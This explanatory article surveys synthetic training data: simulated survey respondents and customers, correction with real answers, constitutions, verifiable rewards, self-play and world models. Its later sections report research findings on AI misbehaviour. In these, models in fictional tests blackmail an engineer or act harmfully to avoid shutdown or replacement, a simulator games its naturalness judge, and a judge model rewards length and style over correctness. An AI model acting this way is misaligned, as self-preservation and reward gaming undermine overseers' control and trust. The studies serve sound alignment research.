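The available figures suggest that synthetic text often makes up between a third and a half of pretraining data. Tramel puts the share at about 40% for Microsoft's 2024 model Phi-4. The share in Nemotron-CC is 30%. It could be nearly half for Arcee's largest Trinity model, if that model trained on all the text DatologyAI generated for the Trinity models. Alibaba used trillions of synthetic tokens for Qwen3. DatologyAI also lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among models whose developers report using rewritten text extensively or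 benefiting from it, but doesn't give the shares for those models.

Generating text takes relatively little computation, which helps explain these quantities. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generation takes about 2. Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens. Smaller generators are often good enough for rewriting, so the computation needed can be lower still.

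### The source sets the limits

Rewriting real documents preserves their proportions as well as their facts. If the support desk rewrites each of its 1,000 real requests ten times, and 50 of the originals are critical, the new set will have 500 critical requests, which is still 5%. But they will describe the same 50 incidents. The rewrites also don't make the estimate of the true share of critical requests more precise. Its standard error is still about 0.7 percentage points, whereas 10,000 separate real requests would reduce it to 0.2. Any kind of request that the originals lack will still be missing.

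The choice of documents matters for the same reason. Pleias used every section of the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider most important, but only the introductions of the next 40,000. SYNTH's topics therefore reflect the priorities of English Wikipedia, even in SYNTH's other languages. Web pages, in contrast, contain little conversation. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although chat is one of the main uses of language models. Rewriting a product page as a conversation corrects the format, but the generator still bases the questions on the page, and real customers may ask about something else.

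## Can models stand in for real people?

A language model can play both the customer and the support agent, so a developer could generate whole conversations without involving any people. But human behaviour is the hardest target for synthetic data, because verifiers and source documents are little help. No single simulated customer can be wrong, so a verifier has nothing to reject, and no document records how people would answer a question they have never been asked.

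The data has to reproduce the variation in people's behaviour, which can be large even in identical situations. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models for *SimulatorArena*. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model. In about a third of these pairs, only one person reached the right answer.

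Predicting individuals well can conflict with getting the proportions of answers right. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, 40% oppose it, and the model has no other information about the members. Its best guess for each person is "support", which is right 60% of the time but produces a survey with unanimous support. Answering "support" at random 60% of the time produces the correct proportions but is right for only 52% of people (0.6² + 0.4²).

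### Silicon samples

Argyle and co-authors introduced "silicon samples" in 2023. They gave GPT-3 backstories in the style of an American election survey and had it answer as each person would. The simulated votes came close to those of real groups, according to *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). But in 2024, Bisbee and co-authors found that ChatGPT's answers to similar questions varied too little, and that about 32% of the statistical effects they checked were in the wrong direction.

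In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested newer models on two large surveys, one of American social attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. They gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic details of real participants. In one version of the prompt, the model had to choose a single answer, and in the other it had to give a probability for every option.

To compare the models' answers with the real ones, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

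JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are the two distributions of answers and M is their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. On the American survey, single answers gave divergences of 0.056 to 0.090, and probabilities gave 0.011 to 0.023. On the world survey, the figures were 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers and 0.037 to 0.046 for probabilities, leaving out the smallest Llama model, which mostly failed to give valid probabilities.

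Single answers do worse because, as in the policy example, a model that gives the most likely answer for each person leaves out the minority view. This is a form of mode collapse. A developer who needs a realistic spread should therefore ask the model for probabilities and have a program draw answers from them.

Chen and colleagues call the lower range essentially the human distribution, which is generous, because the divergence is only 0.019 when 60% of people answer yes to a question and the model predicts 75%. A prediction of 90% gives 0.091. Asking the model for probabilities therefore reduces the error from large to moderate.

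The models were much worse at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the best model and the table were both right 59% of the time, and a standard statistical model was right 62% of the time. On the world survey, the models' single answers were right 17–25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table. The comparison favours the table because it contains real answers to the same questions, and a researcher who had those would have little need for a simulation. But it does show that the models added nothing to what could be predicted from demographics alone.

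### Do simulated groups differ in the right ways?

Companies often want to know which customers hold a view, as well as how many. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10% of the real variation and 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers.

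Always choosing the most likely answer can by itself exaggerate group differences. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group trust banks. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation in trust. If a model gives each person the majority answer of their group, its answers show everyone in the first group trusting banks and nobody in the second, so membership explains 100%. This can't be the whole cause, because the models also exaggerated group differences when they gave probabilities.

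A company that relied on such answers could target the wrong people. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find the group with the most extreme attitude, the models picked the wrong one in 50–72% of cases.

Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, found a different error. They compared models' answers to four questions with those of up to 687 groups, each with its own combination of country, age, education and other traits. In 43 of 52 tests of models without special training, the models' answers differed too little between groups. The two results are partly compatible. If everyone in one group answers 5 on a ten-point scale and everyone in another answers 6, the groups are close together, yet group membership explains all the variation in answers. But Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups were two to four times too large, so the choice of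 questions and models probably matters too.

Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether the same groups were similar to one another in the real and simulated data. They calculated the distance between every pair of groups in each dataset and correlated the two sets of distances. A score of 1 would mean the model ranked the distances perfectly. The median was 0.06, so the models' rankings typically had almost no relation to the real ones. The models' median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but in 157 of 164 tests, predicting the overall average for every group was at least as accurate.

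Training on a country's average answers doesn't solve this. After fine-tuning on Mexican survey data, models moved closer to the Mexican average, but their overall score for representing groups within Mexico fell slightly.

### Simulated people are too consistent

Real people's answers don't always fit together. Someone may love their job and still neglect part of it. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees. The models then answered 68 questions as those employees, about their work and changes at their company. A simulated employee's answers varied less than a real one's, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19.

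The simulated answers were also too coherent. The researchers examined seven indirect effects, in which one attitude would influence another through a third, that were absent from the human data. Four of them appeared in the simulated answers, so a researcher using this data would have found relationships that don't exist. Statistical models trained on the simulated answers predicted real employees' answers less accurately than guessing the average every time.

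The best language model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of realism, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the frequency of each answer and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to the answers of 163 other employees. Anyone who already has that many real answers can therefore generate synthetic ones without a language model.

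Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, report a more favourable result. They gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them complete a different one as that person. They did this for 40 people and 139 pairs of questionnaires, then compared the correlation between each pair with the same correlation in a panel of 2,058 people. For example, if conscientious people in the panel tend to be more patient, simulated conscientious people should be too.

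Across the 139 pairs, the simulated correlations tracked the real ones at r = 0.70 to 0.73 for all three models. That is fairly close to the result for a small human sample, since correlations calculated from only 40 real people tracked the full panel's at r = 0.81. The models predicted the direction of a relationship better than its strength. They got the direction right in 83–87% of pairs, but their correlations were off by an average of 0.19 to 0.32, which is large given that most of the real correlations are weak.

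For individuals, the simulated and real scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.42 when Lee and Wang gave one model a person's answers to 14 questionnaires instead of one. More information can help further. Choi and colleagues report that Park and co-authors gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews, and it predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers when asked again. These improvements came from real information about each person, which a developer has to collect.

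### How simulated customers differ from real ones

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation. τ-bench, a popular test of customer service assistants, uses one to play airline and retail customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Every customer dealt with the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

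The comparison produces an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover communication style, how customers share information, how they deal with uncertainty and how they react to problems. For each behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the simulator does something and H is how often people do it. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. The other two parts compare how often the assistant succeeds and how customers rate it.

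The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. GPT-4o, an older model, illustrates the differences:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tend to give all the details at once, such as a name, an email address and an order number, while a real customer may say only that they need help with a return. When the assistant makes mistakes, people complain, but simulators politely try something else. These differences make the assistant's job easier with simulators, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people.

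The participants were playing a role too, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more. The index also compares overall frequencies, so a simulator that was polite in 15% of messages in every conversation would match people on politeness even if some real customers are always polite and most never are.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found similar patterns in 1,000 real conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. General-purpose models playing the same users wrote between 309 and 2,102 words and included more personal details and more expressions of joy.

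Some differences come from the design of the simulation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the customers in τ-bench can't give up, because their instructions let them stop only once they have achieved their goal. An assistant trained with such customers would never learn what makes people leave. Simulators may also know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies that found this "curse of knowledge" in simulated pupils and in simulated users searching for information.

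Describing these faults to the simulator may not correct them. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt for GPT-5 mini, some of its behaviours became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Training an assistant with simulated users

The differences would matter less if assistants still learned useful habits from unrealistic users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In both cases, the assistant was trained by reinforcement learning, with other models judging its replies.

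Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose the one they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

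More realistic role-playing did help in a separate test on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Starting simulated conversations with a real user's message produced a better assistant, and so did telling the model playing the user to adopt a personality, such as an impatient one. But neither method worked as well as the fitted simulator.

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulator. The table shows how often the resulting assistant beat the original on WildBench, with margins of error of 2 to 3 percentage points.

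| Type of simulator | Model | Assistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, with personality | Qwen2.5 14B | 61.3% |
| Role-playing, with personality | Qwen3 14B | 60.0% |
| Role-playing, with personality | Qwen3 32B | 63.3% |
| Fitted to real conversations | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% |
| Fitted to real conversations | Qwen2.5 14B | 68.4% |
| Fitted to real conversations | Qwen2.5 32B | 75.0% |

Using a larger or newer model made no significant difference when the model role-played a user, but among simulators fitted to real users, the largest was clearly better than the smaller ones. A likely reason is that a larger model can learn users' habits more precisely from examples. Without examples, it may only write more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a user. The assistant in these experiments had just 3 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest assistants.

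The type of task also matters. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-playing model, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. These tasks usually have a right answer, so success depends less on how the user behaves.

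### Making a fitted simulator stay on task

Fitted simulators sound more natural, but they often omit requests their task requires. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user covered at least 80% of the task, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic faults such as repetition, and passed as human on at least one of three AI-text detectors. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong general-purpose model, followed its tasks well but passed as human on a detector in only 10.2% of conversations. The best earlier simulator, from Suh and colleagues, produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time.

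Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on real users' messages. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination),

where quality is 0 if the conversation has a basic fault and 1 if it doesn't. Coverage is the share of the task that the user mentioned, and termination rewards ending the conversation at the right time. A small neural network judged naturalness after learning to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time.

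The network that judges naturalness is the nearest thing to a verifier for human behaviour, but it's easy to exploit. When the researchers kept it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to get full marks by writing longer messages in fewer turns. So they retrained it every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, with real conversations making up half of the examples. A judge that changes during training can drift, like the one that ended up rejecting nearly everything, but the real conversations tied this one to human behaviour. Like any judge that rates examples one at a time, though, it couldn't show whether the simulated users were representative.

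### Correcting many model answers with a few real ones

If a researcher needs only an average, such as the share of customers who would accept a repair, a biased model can still be useful. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a few real answers to measure the model's error and subtract it. As Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, the estimate is

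μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)].

The first part is the model's average prediction for a large number N of people whose details X̃ are known but whose answers are not. The second is the average difference between the real answer Y and the model's prediction f(X) among n survey respondents.

Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, and a model predicts that 62% of them would accept a repair instead of a refund. The company surveys 200 customers at random, and 48% say yes. The model had predicted 60% for those same 200 customers, which was 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all customers is 62% − 12% = 50%. The company doesn't need to assume anything about the model's accuracy, because the survey measures the model's bias.

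The correction can also make the estimate more precise. Its variance is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With 100,000 predictions, the first term hardly matters. The 200 real answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the differences between the real answers and the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.3, then the 200 answers are worth as much as

200 × 0.5² / 0.3² ≈ 556

answers without a model. The margin of error at 95% confidence shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 4. With only 2,000 predictions instead of 100,000, the 200 answers would be worth about 470.

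Real gains are usually much smaller. In general, n answers are worth n / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in answers that the model predicts. The example requires an R² of 0.64. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two American surveys, using census data for the large group. Statistical models trained on survey answers added 7–12%, making 200 answers worth 214 to 224, and language models added less. Wei and Zhu also cite a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how the children were doing at age 15. The best R² was about 0.23, which would make 200 answers worth about 260.

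The correction also depends on the quality of the survey used to make it. Choi and colleagues used 74 real respondents to correct simulated answers about false COVID-19 claims. The true average rating, on a four-point scale, was 2.04. One simulator's average improved from 1.77 to 2.12, but another's worsened from 2.02 to 2.11, probably because the 74 people happened to give slightly high ratings. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a weighted version of the method that reduces the model's influence when its predictions are poor. This prevents a bad model from adding much noise, but it can't correct a survey whose respondents are unrepresentative.

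A researcher may also have to choose between training the model on real answers and using them to correct its results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) recommends saving most of them for the correction. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys to predict on which questions the model's errors will vary most, so that researchers can collect more human answers to those questions.

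Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without correcting any of the simulated people, so it can't produce a training set by itself. But it can help set the proportions of different kinds of people in one. If the support desk's company learns that 50% of customers would accept a repair, the program that assigns traits to simulated customers can make half of them willing to accept one.

### Testing assistants on simulated conversations

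The same correction would work for testing. Suppose an assistant completes 78% of 5,000 tasks with simulated customers. The company picks 200 of the tasks at random and repeats them with people. If the assistant completed 77% of these 200 with the simulator but completes only 64% with people, subtracting the 13-point difference from 78% gives an estimated success rate with people of 65% on all 5,000 tasks. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human conversations alone only if the assistant tends to fail on the same tasks with both kinds of customer.

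Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing widely with simulators and having people complete a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks. People should also judge whether the assistant succeeded. In τ-bench, a program decides this by checking the final state of a database. Participants judged that 71% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed it were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

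Simulators can be better at ranking assistants than at predicting how well each will do. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play real users, based on detailed profiles that included what they knew and how they wrote. Ratings of assistants based on these simulated conversations had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as human testing. But the researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was imitating, so a developer without such conversations couldn't copy the method exactly.

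Even a ranking can be wrong if an assistant is tested with the same simulator it trained with. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the basic role-playing model to one trained with the fitted simulator. Tested with the role-playing model, they scored 88.5 and 88.7, practically a tie. Tested with a new simulator, fitted to conversations from a different period, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. People also preferred the second assistant, so the first test had missed a real difference. Developers should therefore test with a simulator that wasn't used in training and is fitted to different conversations.

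Conversations from an assistant's own users are the best source for estimating how often those users will raise a given problem. The people in the WildChat dataset chose to try a free chatbot, and many of them wanted help with writing or code. A simulator fitted to their messages may capture how people type and change their minds, but a support desk can't use it to estimate how often its own customers will report a smoking battery.

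## Which training methods need fewer examples?

Simulating people well requires real data about them. For many other purposes, a developer can use far fewer examples by changing what the model learns from.

| Learn from | Examples this replaces | What the developer needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | People's ratings of responses | A clear document and a model that can apply it |
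| Checkable rewards | Worked solutions | Problems, a checker and a model that sometimes succeeds |
| Self-made tasks | Collections of problems | A reliable way to check invented tasks |
| Simulated worlds | Recordings of the task | A simulator that behaves like the real world |

These methods still need representative data. The principles, tasks, rewards and simulator have to suit the real cases, and a fault in any of them can affect everything the model learns.

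### Principles in place of human ratings

Preference tuning usually requires people to compare many pairs of responses. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced people's comparisons of harmfulness with 16 written principles. The first stage has four steps:

1. A model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model receives a randomly chosen principle and criticises its own answer in light of it.
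3. The model rewrites the answer to address the criticism.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a language model judges which better fits a principle. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning as usual.

Anthropic no longer needed people to rate harmful answers, but it still used human ratings of helpfulness. It also needed about 183,000 provocative requests, of which people had written about 42,000 and a model generated the rest from examples. If a kind of harmful request was missing from both sets, the model being trained got no practice applying the principles to it.

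Developers now write much longer documents. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses. The document relies mainly on principles rather than rigid rules, but includes a few absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance. The company also said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

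### Do reasons teach more than examples?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations help. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then compared several kinds of extra training data, all generated by Claude.

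| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The written principles seem to have been essential. In the last step of generating the data, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each reply, and without that step the rate of unethical actions was 19%.

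Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, instead taught models principles before showing them any examples. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on synthetic documents that discussed the principles, then fine-tuned them on short conversations. In tests where the model learned that its company might replace it, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included reasoning, without the documents, resulted in rates of 48% and 14%.

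Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach the same result. But the documents contained 41 million tokens, so the method replaced examples with other synthetic text and didn't necessarily reduce the total amount of text. The advantage disappeared for one model when the researchers used many conversations that included reasoning.

The documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In another experiment, the researchers gave two copies of a small Llama model documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents said that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the second's said that they were American. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American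 political opinions.

This is useful if the explanation is right, but a badly worded principle could mislead a model just as easily. When the documents contained only rules, one Qwen model misused its own safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

Training on documents alone may have little effect on a model's behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that chose good actions, and another on documents about systems that chose bad ones. After further training in reasoning, the copies differed as expected on questions that resembled the documents. They showed no consistent difference in realistic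 conversations and no average difference in tests where they acted as agents.

The results are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a specific set of principles, and it left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that combining documents with example conversations had a much larger effect than using either alone.

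A developer still needs real cases to find out whether the principles work. Suppose the support desk's principles include "reassure worried customers". This suits most routine requests, but it could be dangerous when a customer reports a smoking battery. A developer who tested the principle only on requests about forgotten passwords would miss this danger.

### Checkable rewards in place of worked solutions

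Fine-tuning on worked solutions requires a problem, the reasoning and the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only the problem and a way to check the answer, because the model generates the reasoning itself. In simple form, the update is

change in Θ ∝ average of [r(y) − b] × ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is the problem, y is one of the model's attempts and r(y) is its reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline b is typically the average reward of all the attempts. The last term is the change in the parameters Θ that would make attempt y more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, b is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

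DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first prominent public example. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding a base model for correct answers and for using the required format. This training used no worked solutions, but it raised the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the final R1 on a few thousand worked examples. *LongZero* (2026) calls this kind of reinforcement learning the standard recipe for reasoning.

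Li, Sun and Deng give one reason why a model can learn more efficiently from a reward than from a worked solution. If a theorem has 1,024 equally good proofs, a model trained to reproduce one of them has to learn which one the developer chose. That takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information and doesn't make the model's proofs any more correct. A reward for correctness is the same for all of these proofs. Li, Sun and Deng also cite a judge model that was trained only on whether mathematical answers were correct and then worked well on code and logic too.

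The argument holds only if the model can already find a correct answer. Reward-based training can only select from the model's own attempts, so it depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. A worked solution can show the model a method it would never have tried.

People also have to decide which problems to include, and the reward gives no sign that a kind of problem is missing.

### Self-made tasks in place of problem sets

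AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it needed no collection of chess problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. One model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

Each task is based on a program, an input and the program's output. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs each proposed program twice to find the correct output and check that it doesn't vary.

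The reward for inventing a task depends on s, the share of attempts that solve it:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The model earns 0.875 for inventing a task that it solves in one of eight attempts, and nothing for a task that it always or never solves. The reward therefore favors hard tasks that the model can still solve.

The training began with a single trivial program that returns its input. The table gives average scores on standard tests of coding and mathematics.

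| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The best comparable Qwen model trained on human-made problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. For Llama, however, an existing method that used human-made problems scored 20.5, slightly better than training on self-made tasks.

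Zhao and colleagues also report that inventing programming tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, while training on human-made programming problems raised other models' scores by only 0.65 points on average. But four of the six models trained on human-made problems had already learned to follow instructions and started at 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less to gain than the coding model, which started at 23.9 and ended at 39.1.

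"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. AlphaZero started with random moves, but the Qwen models had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, much of it written by people. Training on tasks the model creates itself may mainly help it use that earlier learning more reliably.

### Where do the gains stop?

The gains often stop after a few rounds, and one cause is unreliable checking. R-Zero, a successor to Absolute Zero, has no Python interpreter to check its answers and treats the model's most common answer as correct. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% during training. In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. As the questions get harder, the most common answer is more often wrong, so the model trains on more wrong answers.

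The invented tasks can also stop being useful for training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes that many systems improve quickly and then collapse because their tasks become trivial or impossible. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a less obvious problem, in which tasks look new but require the same reasoning. For example, a question about apples left in a basket and one about money left in an account may need the same subtraction.

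*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of invented tasks stops growing early in training, at about the time the model's progress slows, and that standard diversity measures do not detect this. Forcing more varied vocabulary in these tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 4.4 points on average.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models that make their own tasks still need real ones. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. For each statement the model hadn't yet proved, a second copy of the model generated a related but easier problem. A third copy scored how relevant the new problem was and how clearly it was written.

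Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the statements. The new method eventually solved almost 10% of these. Overall, it solved more statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The fitted curve suggests that the new method would level off at about 67%.

When the researchers removed both the scoring and the link to the unsolved statements, the model still invented many problems of suitable difficulty. But training on them worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method needed the real statements, even though they came without proofs.

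Removing only the scoring did less damage. It lowered the predicted limit from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small drop given that the estimates could vary by about 1.1 points. But the invented problems became much worse. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These problems satisfied the reward for difficulty but taught the model little that was useful.

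Some systems keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model for images and text was still improving after five rounds, which is too few to show where it would stop. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes search agents that were trained without any prepared questions and answers and matched or exceeded conventionally trained ones. They could search for information, so they weren't limited to what the model had already learned. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead uses a small number of human-written problems to guide the invention of new ones.

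### Simulated worlds in place of recordings

A robot can't learn to move objects from text alone, and recording every task with a real robot is slow. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next:

P(next observation, reward | earlier observations, action).

A robot or software agent can then practise inside these predictions, or use them to compare possible actions before it chooses one.

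World models can greatly reduce the number of recordings a task needs. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used one called DayDreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk with about an hour of real-world practice and no demonstrations. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings and more than a million hours of internet video, which is much easier to collect. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

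The same approach works for software. In DreamGym, also from 2025, a language model predicts how a website or other environment would respond to an agent's actions. In some environments, agents that practised only in simulation performed as well as agents that practised in the real environment. But the system used records of real interactions to make its predictions realistic.

Small errors in a world model can add up. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps in a row are right is 37%. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it favours actions that earn high rewards in the simulation, even if they earn them only because the simulation is wrong. A world model may also leave out rare events, so a robot trained in it gets no practice handling them.

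TabPFN, which researchers in Freiburg described in *Nature* in 2025, needs no recordings at all for its main training. It makes predictions from tables, such as which customers will return a product. A program generates its training data in three steps:

1. It invents a causal model, in which some variables affect others through random functions.
2. It runs random numbers through the causal model to produce the rows of a table.
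3. It chooses one column as the target and hides some of its values, which TabPFN has to predict from the rest of the table.

After training on roughly 100 million invented tables, TabPFN could make predictions about a real table without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best earlier methods tuned for four hours.

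TabPFN works because it learns a general method of prediction and not facts about customers or batteries. It approximates the formula

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, φ) P(φ | D), with P(φ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) P(φ).

Here D is the set of real rows with known answers, x is a new row, y is the value to predict, and φ is a possible causal model. P(φ) is how often the program generates that causal model. The user must still supply real rows that are representative of the cases to predict.

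The invented tables also have to resemble real ones. Suppose only two causal models are possible, and the real rows are 20 times as likely under the one the program uses less often. If the program uses that model for 10% of its tables, the model's probability given the real rows is about 69%. If the program uses it for only 0.1%, the probability is about 2%. More real rows can correct a low starting probability, but under Bayes' rule they can't raise a probability of zero. Further training on real tables has improved TabPFN's predictions, which suggests that the invented tables didn't capture everything that matters.

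### What if the model learns to please its grader?

A model trained with a reward can also learn the wrong thing. Li, Sun and Deng trained a judge model to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. By mistake, all the correct examples came from Gemini, which tends to write long answers, and all the incorrect examples came from MiMo, which writes shorter answers. The judge learned to detect length and style. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked careful. The problem disappeared when the researchers balanced the sources.

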